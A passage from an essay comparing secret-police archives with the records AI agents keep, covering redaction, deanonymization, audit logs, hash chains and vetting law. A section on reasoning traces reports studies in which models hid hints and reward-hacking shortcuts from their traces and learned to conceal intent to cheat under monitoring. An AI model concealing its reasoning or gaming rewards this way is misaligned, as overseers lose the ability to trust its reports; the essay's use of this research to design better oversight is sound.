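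OpenAI expected to search the sample for conversations related to the publishers' work and hand over only those. In October 2025 the publishers demanded all 20 million conversations, though they estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant.

OpenAI objected that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters or ask about their immigration status, and that such conversations remain private even without a name. It also argued that names can be recovered. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting to limit the evidence, but the example is fair, particularly in a dispute with the New York Times.

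The publishers replied that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. Judge Ona Wang, who had also ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, sided with them in November 2025. She also considered the logs relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. In December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she relied on the logs' de-identification and on a protective order that limits what the recipients may do with them.

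District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The litigation was still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

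German archivists first select the papers that a reader is entitled to see, then redact them. The court instead let the publishers have the whole sample and relied on redaction to protect people whose conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers understandably didn't want OpenAI, the company they were suing, to do the selecting. But an independent expert could have searched the sample using terms that the publishers kept secret from OpenAI, then released only the matches and some random conversations to check for anything the search had missed.

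### How much does automated redaction miss?

Nobody can redact 20 million conversations by hand, so software has to do it. At this scale, even accurate software misses many names. Suppose a log of a million entries contains 100,000 names. Software that catches 99 per cent of them still misses 1,000.

The risk to one person depends on how often they appear. If Anna's name is in 20 entries and the software has a 1 per cent chance of missing it each time, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. This assumes the misses are independent. In practice, software is likely to miss the same unusual name repeatedly, so most people would face a lower risk than this and a few would face a much higher one. If the software replaces Anna's name with "Tenant 4417" throughout, a reader who finds one entry containing both the name and the label can identify her in the other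 entries too.

Software also hides things it shouldn't. If it does this in 1 per cent of the 900,000 entries without a name, it damages 9,000 of them, much as Staadt's caseworkers did with the cat.

Even if every name were removed, the remaining facts could identify someone. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested a commercial Microsoft tool that removes personal details. The tool failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a set of medical case descriptions. Someone who knew a few harmless facts about a patient could use them to find that patient's record and infer the rest.

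AI has also made the AOL reporters' kind of detective work much easier. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined interviews that Anthropic had published without the participants' names. Using an ordinary AI model with web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used AI to match accounts that belonged to the same person on different sites or at different times. When set so that 90 per cent of its matches were correct, their system found up to 68 per cent of all true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

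These attacks work best on people who have written a lot in public, and scientists are unusually easy to trace. A stranger would have more trouble tracing Anna, but her landlord or a colleague already knows many of the facts a stranger would have to look up. An operator should therefore treat a de-identified record as still personal, and limit who can read it and what they may do with it.

### What to store when the agent acts

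Archivists have to work out people's roles from papers that are decades old, often without knowing why the Stasi wrote something down. An operator can avoid most of this work by recording each person's role and the reason for each entry while the agent is acting. For Ben's complaint, the record might hold the following.

| Stored with the entry | Ben's complaint |
|---|---|
| People in it, by reference number | Ben, Anna |
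| Role of each | Ben made the complaint; Anna is its subject |
| Original purpose | To deal with noise |
| How the office got it | Ben sent it through the office's website |
| Why the agent opened it | It searched for everything about Anna's address |
| Where the agent reused it | The first sentence of the reasoning trace; the fraud label |

The original purpose and the source matter most, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later. As the Kohl ruling shows, if the office can't tell whether the note on the sister came from Anna or from a leaked medical file, it has to assume the more sensitive source.

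The last row prevents a different mistake, which is hiding the original note about the sister's illness but leaving copies visible. An agent may repeat the information in its reasoning trace, in a tool call and in an e-mail. Models paraphrase, so software can't reliably find every copy afterwards. But it can record which documents the agent had open when it wrote each passage, so a person redacting the record would know where to look.

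The separate index of names suggested earlier would also help with redaction. When the agent opens Anna's file, the software can identify her from the tenant database, write "Person 1" in the log and keep her name in the index. This is more reliable than using another program to recognise names years later, though it will miss people who appear only in free text, such as a friend Ben mentions in passing. Those entries still need a search for names and, if the consequences are serious, a human check.

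Software can assign many of the roles automatically because it records who submitted a form and which official approved an action, but these labels shouldn't be final. A wrong label could identify a victim as an accuser. Hungary's tapes carry the same risk because they list both informers and the people they watched. Corrections should be new, dated entries that leave the old label in the original.

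The operator should also keep a list of what it hid from each reader, which rule it applied, and who made the decision. The next person redacting the same entry can then follow the earlier decision or give a reason for changing it. An outsider could also use the list to check whether the operator hid Ben's name to protect him or to conceal its own mistakes.

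## How far can a record be believed?

On 4 November 2026 Hungary published the names of up to 60,000 people whom its communist-era secret police had listed as informers, according to Euronews' *Communist-era informer files released in Hungary* (2026). One of them was Sándor Lezsák, a former member of parliament whom the secret police had kept under surveillance and who was not an informer. He had hosted a well-known opposition meeting at his home in 1987.

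The Historical Archives, which had compiled the database, deleted his entry that night. The next day its director, Gergő Bendegúz Cseh, apologised and said the database had presented about 160 people who had been under surveillance as informers, according to infoGyőr's *Ügynökakták* (2026). The final count was 164, according to Haász's *Összesen 164 embert tüntettek fel valótlanul ügynökként* (2026).

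### How watched people became informers

The error came from magnetic tapes that held the secret police's register of informers, which also listed the people the informers were meant to watch. When officers recruited someone, they worked out whom the recruit could report on and added those names to the recruit's card. The register used code 04 for active informers, 07 for informers the service had dropped, and 05 for people under surveillance.

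The archive received the tape data on 5 October from the Constitution Protection Office, Hungary's domestic security service. The data came as a spreadsheet with each person's name, birthplace, address, file number and code in a single cell, so the archive used software to split the text into columns. In 164 rows the code was not in its usual place, and the software classed those people as informers.

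Suppose, to simplify, that the software looks for the code at the end of each row, but one row has its 05 in the middle. The software will miss it. If it labels names on the informer register "informer" by default, it will record a watched person as an informer without any warning. It would be much safer for the software to write "role unknown" and leave the row for a person to check.

Cseh said the archive had checked its two paper sources several times but had run out of time to check the tapes. A fairly small check would probably have found a mistake. Comparing 1,000 random entries with the original rows would have had about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 164 errors.

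*Elhárították az informatikai hibát* (Barta, 2026) reports that the archive had removed all the misidentified people from the list by the morning of 6 November. The data protection authority opened an inquiry under the GDPR. Its president, Attila Péterfalvi, said it would also look at whoever had supplied the data. Cseh offered to resign, and Prime Minister Péter Magyar said on 13 November that in his personal opinion Cseh could not stay, as Ancsy (2026) reports in *Magyar Péter*.

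It is still unclear whether the list contains other mistakes. On 12 November the opposition party Fidesz said another 23 people had complained that the list wrongly included them or a dead relative. Its statement, which NKT (2026) published in *Ügynökakták*, gave no details of these cases, and Fidesz was using the affair to attack the government.

Some of the reporting was wrong too. Journalists and politicians claimed that the archive had listed several thousand people under surveillance as informers. Urfi (2026) traced the claim to a written summary that left out the second half of a sentence from an interview with Cseh.

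### Why a rare error did so much harm

The 164 errors among about 60,000 names give an error rate of 0.27 per cent. Cseh's figure of 60,000 covers all three sources in one report and only the tapes in another, but this makes little difference to the rate. If the tapes held 55,000 people, RTL.hu's figure, the rate was 0.30 per cent.

But this error could affect only watched people, not real informers, and watched people are a much smaller group. If the tapes held 5,000 of them, for example, the software wrongly listed one in 30 as an informer.

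The low overall error rate also made it harder for the victims to defend themselves. Suppose that half of the real informers on the list denied informing, as did all 164 misidentified people. There would be about 29,900 false denials and 164 true ones. Someone who dismissed every denial as a lie would be right more than 99 per cent of the time while misjudging all 164 victims.

Lezsák had the advantage of being famous. The archive had received hundreds of e-mails by the next day, but Cseh said none reported a similar mistake. The others were cleared because the archive looked for more cases like Lezsák's. Without him, an unknown pensioner with code 05 might have stayed on the list for a long time.

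Corrections also reach fewer people than accusations. About 1.1 million people had searched the lists by 9 November, according to RTL.hu, and some of them will have seen a wrong entry and never looked again. The archive could publish a list of the people it had misidentified, but this would reveal that the secret police had watched them, which some may want to keep private. It would be better to let each person choose between a public correction and a letter they can show to others.

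The historian Csaba Katona told RTL.hu that the mistake would make people doubt the rest of the data. This helps real informers, who can now blame the software too.

This implies that operators should test the role labels in AI action records separately from other data. A test that counts all errors equally would give a misspelled street name the same weight as an entry that lists Ben as having committed fraud when he only complained about noise.

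### What a file is evidence of

Even an accurate copy of the register shows only what the secret police wrote down. Péterfalvi warned in an interview with Sereg (2026, *Péterfalvi Attila szerint nem biztos, hogy ügynök volt*) that not everyone on the list was necessarily an informer. László Nógrádi, a former minister, says he never reported on anyone and that the secret police made out a card on him without his knowledge during his military service (Bábel, 2026, *A volt KDNP-s miniszter, Nógrádi László szerint megfigyelt volt, nem pedig megfigyelő*). János Béres, a former head of military intelligence, told Átlátszó (2026, *„Nem voltam besúgó, nem voltam zsarolható*) that he had been in contact with military counterintelligence as a teenager because he wanted to work in intelligence, but had never been an informer.

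Both men have an obvious reason to deny it, and Cseh maintains that the paper sources list only people who really belonged to the informer network. But other countries have had to take similar claims seriously.

Czechoslovakia's secret police, the StB, opened files on people it was thinking of recruiting and called them "candidates for secret collaboration". Officers could investigate a candidate for months without the candidate knowing. Many candidates never became informers, because they refused or the officers lost interest.

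The 1991 vetting law barred former collaborators from many public posts. It put candidates in a group of possible "conscious collaborators", and a commission was supposed to work out which of them had knowingly helped the StB. In November 1992 the federal Constitutional Court struck this group from the law because the StB's records were not reliable enough to decide that. The rest of the law stayed in force.

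Clearing one's name could take years, as it did for the dissident Jan Kavan. He had smuggled banned books into Czechoslovakia from London, where he had also met an embassy official who turned out to be an StB officer. A parliamentary commission named Kavan as a collaborator in 1991. He said he had not known that the official worked for the StB, and a court cleared him in 1996.

Some people signed a pledge under pressure to inform for the East German secret police, then avoided meetings, supplied nothing useful, or told their friends about it, which made them worthless as informers. German law still counts them as informers because they agreed to supply information. The pledge is good evidence that they agreed, but other evidence is needed to show whether they harmed anyone. A file without reports doesn't prove that they harmed no one, because officers destroyed many papers in 1989.

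Secret police officers had an incentive to exaggerate, because they had recruitment targets and their careers depended on looking productive. An officer could write up an ordinary conversation as a report from a source, or make a reluctant contact sound keen. Inventing an informer was riskier, at least in the Stasi, where superiors sometimes came to meetings to check. Nobody knows how common exaggeration was, and former informers have good reason to overstate it.

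The anthropologist Katherine Verdery began fieldwork in Romania in 1973 and kept returning, and the Securitate compiled a 2,781-page file on her. In *My Life as a Spy* (2018), she describes reading in it that she was supposedly a CIA agent and a Hungarian agitator. The officers had recorded many of her movements and conversations correctly, but they expected foreign researchers to be spies, so they interpreted her ordinary questions to villagers as intelligence work.

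Verdery argues, in this book and in *Secrets and Truths* (2014), that such a file is better evidence of how the Securitate worked and thought than of what the person in it was like. The files are still useful, because historians can check an event in several places. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, for example, compared his Stasi file with the diary he had kept at the time. How far a record can be believed also depends heavily on what kind of document it is.

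| In the file | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A card or register entry | An officer took an interest in the person | Whether the person knew |
| A signed pledge | The person agreed to inform | Whether they ever did, and under what pressure |
| An officer's account of a meeting | The two probably met | Whether the officer exaggerated |
| A report in the informer's handwriting | The informer passed this on | Whether it was true |
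| The same report in the target's file | Officers thought it worth using | Whether it was true |

An AI agent's record can mix observation and conclusion in the same way. In Anna's case, "Neighbour hears two people" is something Ben reported, "Undeclared occupant?" is the agent's guess, and "possible fraud" is a label based on that guess. When the landlord read that label in an e-mail, it may have looked like a finding. The record should therefore mark each statement as something the agent read, something it inferred or something a person confirmed.

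### Dispute notes, the right of reply and lawsuits

Article 4(2) of the Stasi Records Act provides a modest remedy for false statements. If the person a statement refers to contests it, or somebody establishes that it is wrong, the archive must note this on a separate sheet attached to the record. The original stays unchanged. This kind of dispute note suits records that other people may still need as evidence.

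The United Nations' 2005 updated principles against impunity are more specific. Under Principle 17, everyone should be able to find out whether their name is in a state archive and to challenge the information about them through a right of reply. The challenged document should carry a cross-reference to the reply, and the archive should provide both whenever anyone asks for the document. The principles are not binding law, but these steps guard against a reply being filed and never seen.

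A dispute note doesn't establish who is right. Real informers can write one too, and readers may discount all such notes. People who want a decision have to go to court, and it is often unclear whom to sue. The secret police no longer exist, the archive can say it only looks after the file, and the ministry can say it no longer has the file.

StB files list the Czech politician Andrej Babiš as an agent. He sued the Nation's Memory Institute, which holds the files in Slovakia, and won, but in 2017 the Slovak Constitutional Court overturned the judgments, partly because the institute was the wrong defendant. He then turned to the interior ministry, which settled with him in 2024.

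Ivan Turek, a Slovak whom the StB had also registered as a collaborator, found someone to sue but could not get the evidence he needed. The Slovak courts required him to prove that the StB had broken its own rules when it registered him, but those rules were secret. In *Turek v. Slovakia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this burden was unrealistic and that Slovakia had violated his right to private life.

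Anna could face similar difficulties. The housing office might blame the company that developed the AI model, and the developer might blame the office's instructions. Where several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the GDPR sensibly lets a person claim the full amount from any of them and leaves them to divide the cost. Turek's case suggests another rule, that the organisation holding the record should have to justify it. Anna shouldn't have to prove how an AI agent she has never seen went wrong.

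She should also be able to add a dispute note, but a separate sheet would not work well in a database because another AI agent might read only the field containing "possible fraud" and miss the note. The office should store the dispute in the same field as the label, so that no program can retrieve one without the other. The software could also block an agent from acting on a disputed label until a person has reviewed it. The note must be redacted before others see it, since Anna might use it to accuse Ben or describe her sister's health.

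If Anna wins, the GDPR requires the office to notify everyone it sent the label to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In this case, the office only has to e-mail the landlord.

### Four ways an AI action record can fail

People often call a log "reliable" without saying in what respect. It helps to assess a record's completeness, fidelity, truth and integrity separately, because it can have three of these and lack the fourth.

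| Property | Question | Failure in a police file | Failure in Anna's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the record include everything relevant that happened? | Officers shredded an informer's reports | The log omits the note on her sister |
| Fidelity | Does each entry keep the details a reader needs? | Software puts code 05 in the wrong column | The log mentions an e-mail but leaves out its text |
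| Truth | Is what the entry says correct? | An officer calls an anthropologist a spy | Ben heard a television, and Anna lives alone |
| Integrity | Is the entry unchanged since someone wrote it? | Somebody removes a page | A manager changes the time of Clara's approval |

Nian and colleagues propose measures for the first two. Their *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity* is the share of required fields that a reader can recover for each recorded action.

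Suppose the housing office's agent took five actions: it opened three documents, set the fraud label and sent the e-mail. If the log omits the opening of the note on the sister, the coverage rate is 4/5, or 80 per cent. Suppose also that each action needs four fields: the time, the operation, the arguments and the result. The log keeps all four for the label and the e-mail, but only the time and operation for the other two documents. Average fidelity across the four logged actions is then (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 75 per cent.

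The log leaves out what Anna most needs to know, the illness and what Ben actually wrote, even though these scores seem tolerable. As with the Hungarian list, an average can hide the one entry that matters. An operator should therefore set a higher standard for actions that affect people than for other actions.

Nian and colleagues also admit a gap in their measures. If the log contains no approval step, an auditor may not be able to tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. A name missing from the Hungarian database is ambiguous in the same way. Nian and colleagues suggest that the software could explicitly log the start and end of each stage.

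The evidence on existing systems is indirect. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The scan did not rate the projects' logs, but an insecure tool is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

Better records seem practical. Aegis, the program used in the speed test that Nian and colleagues report, sits between an AI agent and its tools. It records the arguments, output and decision for each action. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions. The test set was fixed, though, and attackers who know how Aegis works might get past it.

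The researchers also tested whether auditors could recover lost information. Their method hides a statistical signal in the text each AI agent writes, so that someone with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which part. It attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test, with every agent's identifier removed, it attributed only 21 to 25 per cent correctly, compared with at most 4 per cent for other methods. Like the reassembly of torn Stasi papers, the method is useful when the original record is gone but is a poor substitute for keeping it. It also can't show whether an agent complied with a rule.

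### The agent's account and other systems' logs

To calculate a coverage rate, an auditor must know how many actions the agent took. The agent's own record can't establish this, because any action it omits is also missing from its total, so the auditor needs a record from another source.

In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that every participant keep its own record. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its decisions and actions, and each outside service records the requests it receives. Every request carries a shared identifier so an auditor can match the records later. The paper is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and has no official standing.

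The service's record is valuable because it shows the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reported. Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's record of itself is useful, but point out that it can't give an outsider firm proof. They also warn that a recorder under the same control as the agent could collude with it.

In the housing office, the tenant database would record that somebody set the fraud label at 14:02, and the mail server would have a copy of the message to the landlord. If the agent wrote in its account that it "asked the landlord to confirm who lives in the flat", but the message describes Anna as suspected of fraud, the investigator should trust the mail server's copy. If the server has a message that is missing from the agent's record, the record is incomplete.

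Other systems' logs don't show why the agent acted, though. The Philadelphia police had the false murder tip on their own website from the start but couldn't tell where it had come from, which Anthropic's transcripts explained. Another system's log is also not fully independent of the agent's record if the same office runs both systems, as it would with the tenant database. The mail server of the landlord's e-mail provider would give more independent evidence.

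### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace looks like the missing explanation, but something that never appears in the trace can still influence the model.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the suggested answer, which meant the hint had almost certainly influenced it, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

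They also trained models on tasks where a shortcut earned a reward without solving the problem. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of their traces.

These models date from early 2025, and the figures may differ for current ones. The questions were also easy enough for a model to use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models found it much harder to hide their reasoning when a task was hard enough that they had to work through it in writing. A trace is therefore probably better evidence of the reasoning behind a complicated plan than behind a quick judgement, and a fraud label on a tenant is more like a quick judgement.

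Training can make traces less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. A developer that trains traces to look respectable will get traces that look respectable even when the model misbehaves, much as secret police chiefs who rewarded recruitment got reports of successful recruitment.

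Investigators should read a trace as they would an officer's report. If Anna's trace mentions her sister's illness, they have good reason to look into it, but the illness may have mattered even if the trace doesn't mention it.

A better test is to run the agent again without the note. Suppose it labels Anna as "possible fraud" in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 5 of 20 without it. The illness then clearly made a difference, whatever the trace contains. This test is an inference from how the hint experiments worked. It requires the office to have kept the agent's instructions, everything it read, and access to the same version of the model. Developers retire old models, so an investigator in three years' time might be unable to run the test.

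### What a hash chain proves

Integrity is the easiest of the four properties to protect with mathematics. A hash function, H, computes the short fingerprints mentioned earlier. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

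hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two texts. Suppose entry 1 records that the agent opened Ben's complaint, entry 2 records the fraud label, and entry 3 records the e-mail. If a manager later changes entry 1, its fingerprint h₁ no longer matches. Recalculating h₁ makes h₂ wrong, and correcting h₂ makes h₃ wrong.

The manager could still recalculate the whole chain, or cut off its last few entries, and it would look consistent. To prevent this, someone outside the office needs a copy of the latest fingerprint. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest a transparency log, a public or shared list that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. Once the log holds h₃, the manager can't replace any of the three entries without an auditor noticing. The receipts suggested earlier for affected parties would provide the same check on a small scale.

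Redaction seems to conflict with this, since blacking out Ben's name would change the entry and break the chain. The solution is to give every field its own fingerprint:

cⱼ = H(rⱼ ‖ nameⱼ ‖ valueⱼ)

The software generates a new random number rⱼ, called a salt, for each field. The entry that goes into the chain is the list of its field fingerprints. The office gives Anna the value and salt of each field it shows her, so that she can calculate the fingerprint herself, and only the fingerprint of each field it hides. She then has the full list of fingerprints and can check that the entry belongs to the chain.

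| Field | What the office gives Anna | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Possible fraud", and the salt | This is the label the software recorded |
| Source's role | "Made a noise complaint", and the salt | Nobody has since changed the role |
| Source's name | The fingerprint only | The record has a name here, which she can't read |

If an ombudsman later decides that Anna may know the name, the office gives her "Ben" and the salt. She can then confirm that the software originally recorded this name and that the office didn't substitute a more convenient neighbour's name afterwards.

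As with deleted entries, the salts prevent guessing. Without them, Anna could find Ben by calculating the fingerprint of every name in her building.

The fingerprint should also include the field's name. Otherwise somebody could move a value to another field and the fingerprint would still match. The software must also mark where each part ends, because "1" joined to "23" gives the same text as "12" joined to "3". The Hungarian archive had trouble with this kind of run-together text. If the secret police had sealed each code to its field, a check would have found the 164 errors before publication.

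But a hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent wrongly records an undeclared occupant, the chain protects that mistake just as it would protect a correct entry. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would add attestation, a signed statement about which software produced the record and in what configuration. That makes a record harder to forge, but the genuine software can still be wrong.

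The chain doesn't show that the record is complete either. If the software never logs the note on Anna's sister, an auditor will find no broken link. The database that holds the note may have its own record of the agent opening it. To find out whether anybody else lives in the flat, the office would have to ask Anna.

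## What may employers, courts, researchers and reporters do with the records?

The Stasi Records Act lets outsiders use the files only for purposes it lists, a rule lawyers call purpose limitation. An employer, a prosecutor and a historian can all ask about the same informer, but they will get different papers and are allowed to use them in different ways.

### What the German law permits

Article 19 of the act requires the archive to check, before it answers a public body or a company, that the purpose of the request is on the list of permitted purposes and within the requester's responsibilities. The archive must also work out how much of the file that purpose requires. It checks requests from courts and prosecutors only if it has a particular reason to.

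The archive then reveals as little as it can. It first answers in writing. If that isn't enough, the requester may read the records, and if that isn't enough either, the archive provides copies. It lends originals only when they are indispensable, usually as evidence.

Vetting means checking office-holders against the files. Articles 20 and 21 allow it for ministers, members of parliament, judges, senior officials, senior army officers, sports officials and the coaches of national teams. The check covers only whether the person worked for the Stasi or a foreign intelligence service, and the person has to know about the check. Anything they did before age 18 doesn't count. For most posts, the archive also ignores informing that ended before 1976, unless the informer committed a crime or violated basic principles of humanity. It reports nothing about someone who signed a pledge if the records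 show that they never supplied information.

In the 2017 edition from the Federal Commissioner for the Stasi Records, most of these checks were due to end in 2019. Parliament later extended them to the end of 2030, and the Stasi Records Archive's *Access to Records* still lists them as available.

Other articles deal with readers who have more power over people, and with what happens after the archive has answered:

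- **Prosecution (Article 23).** Prosecutors may use information about people the Stasi spied on to pursue crimes connected with the East German or Nazi regimes. They may also use it for a list of serious crimes such as murder, hostage-taking and arson. Tax evasion isn't on the list. Police may use the files to stop an immediate and substantial threat to public safety.
- **Intelligence services (Article 25).** They may not use information about persons concerned or third parties, except to protect their own or allied staff or to catch foreign spies. They may use other papers if these are about espionage, violent extremism or terrorism.
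- **Later use (Article 29).** Recipients may use what they get only for the purpose they gave. A new purpose must also be on the list, and the archive must agree to it if the information is about persons concerned or third parties.
- **Notification (Article 30).** When the archive passes on information about a person concerned, it must normally tell them what it sent and to whom.

A worrying exception in Article 25 lets the interior minister order the archive to give up certain intelligence records without keeping a copy, if leaving them there would harm the country. A parliamentary panel has to consent, but afterwards the archive could no longer check what anyone did with them.

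### Information gained by spying

Article 5 prohibits people from using information against someone if the Stasi got it by spying on them. Otherwise the Stasi's spying would go on harming people after the Stasi was gone. If officers bugged a teacher's flat in 1975 and heard that she drank heavily, a school that considers hiring her in 1993 may not hold the drinking against her, even if the report was accurate.

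The ban has exceptions. If the teacher claims compensation for persecution and her file shows that part of her claim is untrue, the authority may use the file to reject that part. A similar exception applies to disputes about protecting someone's privacy. Article 5 also doesn't apply to the prosecutions and emergencies in Article 23, so if the microphone had recorded her admitting to a murder, a prosecutor could try to use the recording, though the ordinary rules on criminal evidence might exclude it.

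### Researchers and reporters must propose a topic

Researchers and reporters may use the files to study how the Stasi and the East German state worked. They have to propose a topic, such as the Stasi's activities in a particular village church. They can't ask whether a certain bishop was an informer, because archivists treat that as a fishing exercise, as Matthews (2017) explains in *How the Stasi archive handles potentially incriminating information*. But if the files on the church show that the bishop informed, the researcher may publish that.

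Reporters try to get round this rule. Archivists told Matthews that requests arrive as soon as somebody takes a political post. Jedlitschka, who works at the archive, conceded that a "creative journalist" could probably find a historical topic that produced files on present-day politicians. Reporters had asked for Angela Merkel's files many times without success. Merkel said in 2009 that the Stasi had tried to recruit her and failed, but the archive would not release anything about it because her privacy took precedence.

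Articles 32 to 34 also limit what people working on an approved project can see. The archive provides information about officers, adult informers and public figures acting in their official roles, and about people who consent or who died at least 30 years ago. Scholars at universities and research institutions can also see victims' names if their work requires it and they are bound to secrecy, but journalists can't. Scholars may not take copies of those pages, so they write them out by hand. Nobody may use copies for another purpose or pass them on.

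The topic rule keeps some discoveries from being published. While researching a KGB campaign that blamed the Pentagon for AIDS, the historian Douglas Selvage came across two people who had spied for the Stasi in West Germany. One was now active in local politics. Selvage couldn't name either because their cases weren't closely enough related to the approved topic.

Researchers also can't check what the archive has left out, because they aren't allowed to see its registers, which contain victims' personal data. Hubertus Knabe, who then ran the memorial at a former Stasi prison in Berlin, compared this to a lottery in which a researcher gets some papers but never learns whether there were more. Knabe also wanted a public register of all collaborators. His complaint about the hidden registers is stronger than that proposal, because an archive could describe its holdings in more detail without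 naming anybody.

### Dismissal, exposure and confession

Germany leaves the consequences of vetting to the employer, but other countries wrote them into their laws.

The Czech Republic relied on dismissal. The 1991 law required people in senior posts in ministries, the army, state companies and state broadcasting to have a certificate from the interior ministry, and those whom the StB had registered as collaborators had to leave. It didn't cover elected politicians.

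Hungary relied on exposure. From 1994, panels of judges checked members of parliament and other senior figures for a compromising past. Anyone found to have one could resign quietly. If they refused, the judges could publish the finding but could not dismiss them. In 1997 the judges called on the prime minister, Gyula Horn, to resign over his past, but he stayed in office.

A 1997 Polish law required office-holders to declare whether they had worked for the secret police. Those who admitted it could legally keep their posts, although the state published the admission. Anyone whom a court found to have lied was barred from public office for ten years.

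### The trust experiments

Supporters of all three systems hoped that vetting would help people trust the new state. The sociologists Roman David and Susanne Choi tested this with an experiment in the three countries in May and June 2007 (David 2011, *Lustration and Transitional Justice*). Survey companies interviewed about 1,000 people in each country face to face and told them a story about a Mr Novak, who had secretly reported on his colleagues under communism and had recently got a job in a government ministry.

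The rest of the story varied. Novak was either dismissed or kept on, the authorities either published details of his past or published nothing, and he either confessed to it or denied it. The researchers also varied whether the confession or the publication came first, which made 16 versions. Each respondent heard one at random and then answered four questions about whether they trusted the ministry and expected it to be efficient, lawful and loyal to democracy. The answers added up to a score from 0 to 16.

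The table shows how much each measure raised the average score compared with its opposite.

| Measure | All three countries | Czech Republic | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 2.87 | 3.83 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| Exposure | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Confession | 0.95 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.57 |

Dismissal worked best in all three countries, even in Hungary, where it almost never happened. Confession had about a third of the effect. The differences for exposure were small enough to be chance in every country, as was the difference for confession in Poland, whose law relied on confession. David suggests that Catholic Poles may have set a higher standard for a genuine confession. That is a guess, though confession in Poland worked better when Novak made it before anyone had exposed him.

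A real case in Germany also suggests that denial makes things worse. Matthews reports that Berlin's housing secretary came under pressure for not telling an earlier employer about having been a Stasi cadet, and resigned in January 2017.

*Lustration systems and trust* (Choi and David, 2012) also examined trust in Novak himself. Confession and, more surprisingly, dismissal increased it. Exposure, which made the details public, reduced it without clearly helping the government.

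The experiment was a poor test of exposure because every respondent already knew that Novak had informed. David could only compare publishing further details, such as Novak's cover name, with publishing nothing. Revealing a past that people didn't know about might have a much larger effect.

More importantly, David told respondents as fact that Novak had reported on his colleagues, leaving out doubtful evidence to keep it from influencing their answers. But real vetting often relies on doubtful evidence, so a dismissal that reassures the public may also punish someone who never informed.

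### Critics of vetting

Many critics objected to vetting on principle. David reports that Havel and Michnik, both former dissidents, doubted that the files were reliable enough for it. Schwarz argued that dismissals served the new elite much as purges had served the old one. Horne and Levi argued that borrowing the old regime's methods made the new state less credible. The experiment is evidence against Horne and Levi's claim, since none of the three measures reduced trust in the ministry.

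Others doubt that vetting changed much. Justice in Conflict's *Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust* (2024) points out that many collaborators stayed in positions of trust and that people kept electing and appointing informers. Trust rose less than supporters had predicted. *Trust in Government and Government Effectiveness*, a study of vetting and truth commissions, found that only early vetting was clearly associated with trust in government, though more extensive programmes seemed to make government more effective.

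These findings are compatible with the experiment, which measured people's reactions minutes after a story about one man. A real vetting programme takes years, and people judge their government by many other things in the meantime. Countries that vetted early may also have differed in ways that made their governments easier to trust.

The laws may also have influenced the opinions that politicians used to justify them. In *Transitional justice and changing memories of the past in Central Europe*, David (2015) found that people's views of the same wrongdoing in the three countries reflected their own country's vetting law.

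An organisation in trouble over an AI agent should be careful with these results. If the housing office dismissed Clara over Anna's fraud label, the public might well trust the office more. That would give the office an incentive to blame her even if the real fault was a system that gave her one button and ten seconds. Employers should therefore have to show what an employee did wrong and let the employee see the evidence.

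### Matyjek v. Poland

Tadeusz Matyjek, a member of the Polish parliament, declared that he had not collaborated with the communist secret services. An official called the Commissioner of the Public Interest accused him of lying. The courts agreed, which meant a ten-year ban from public office.

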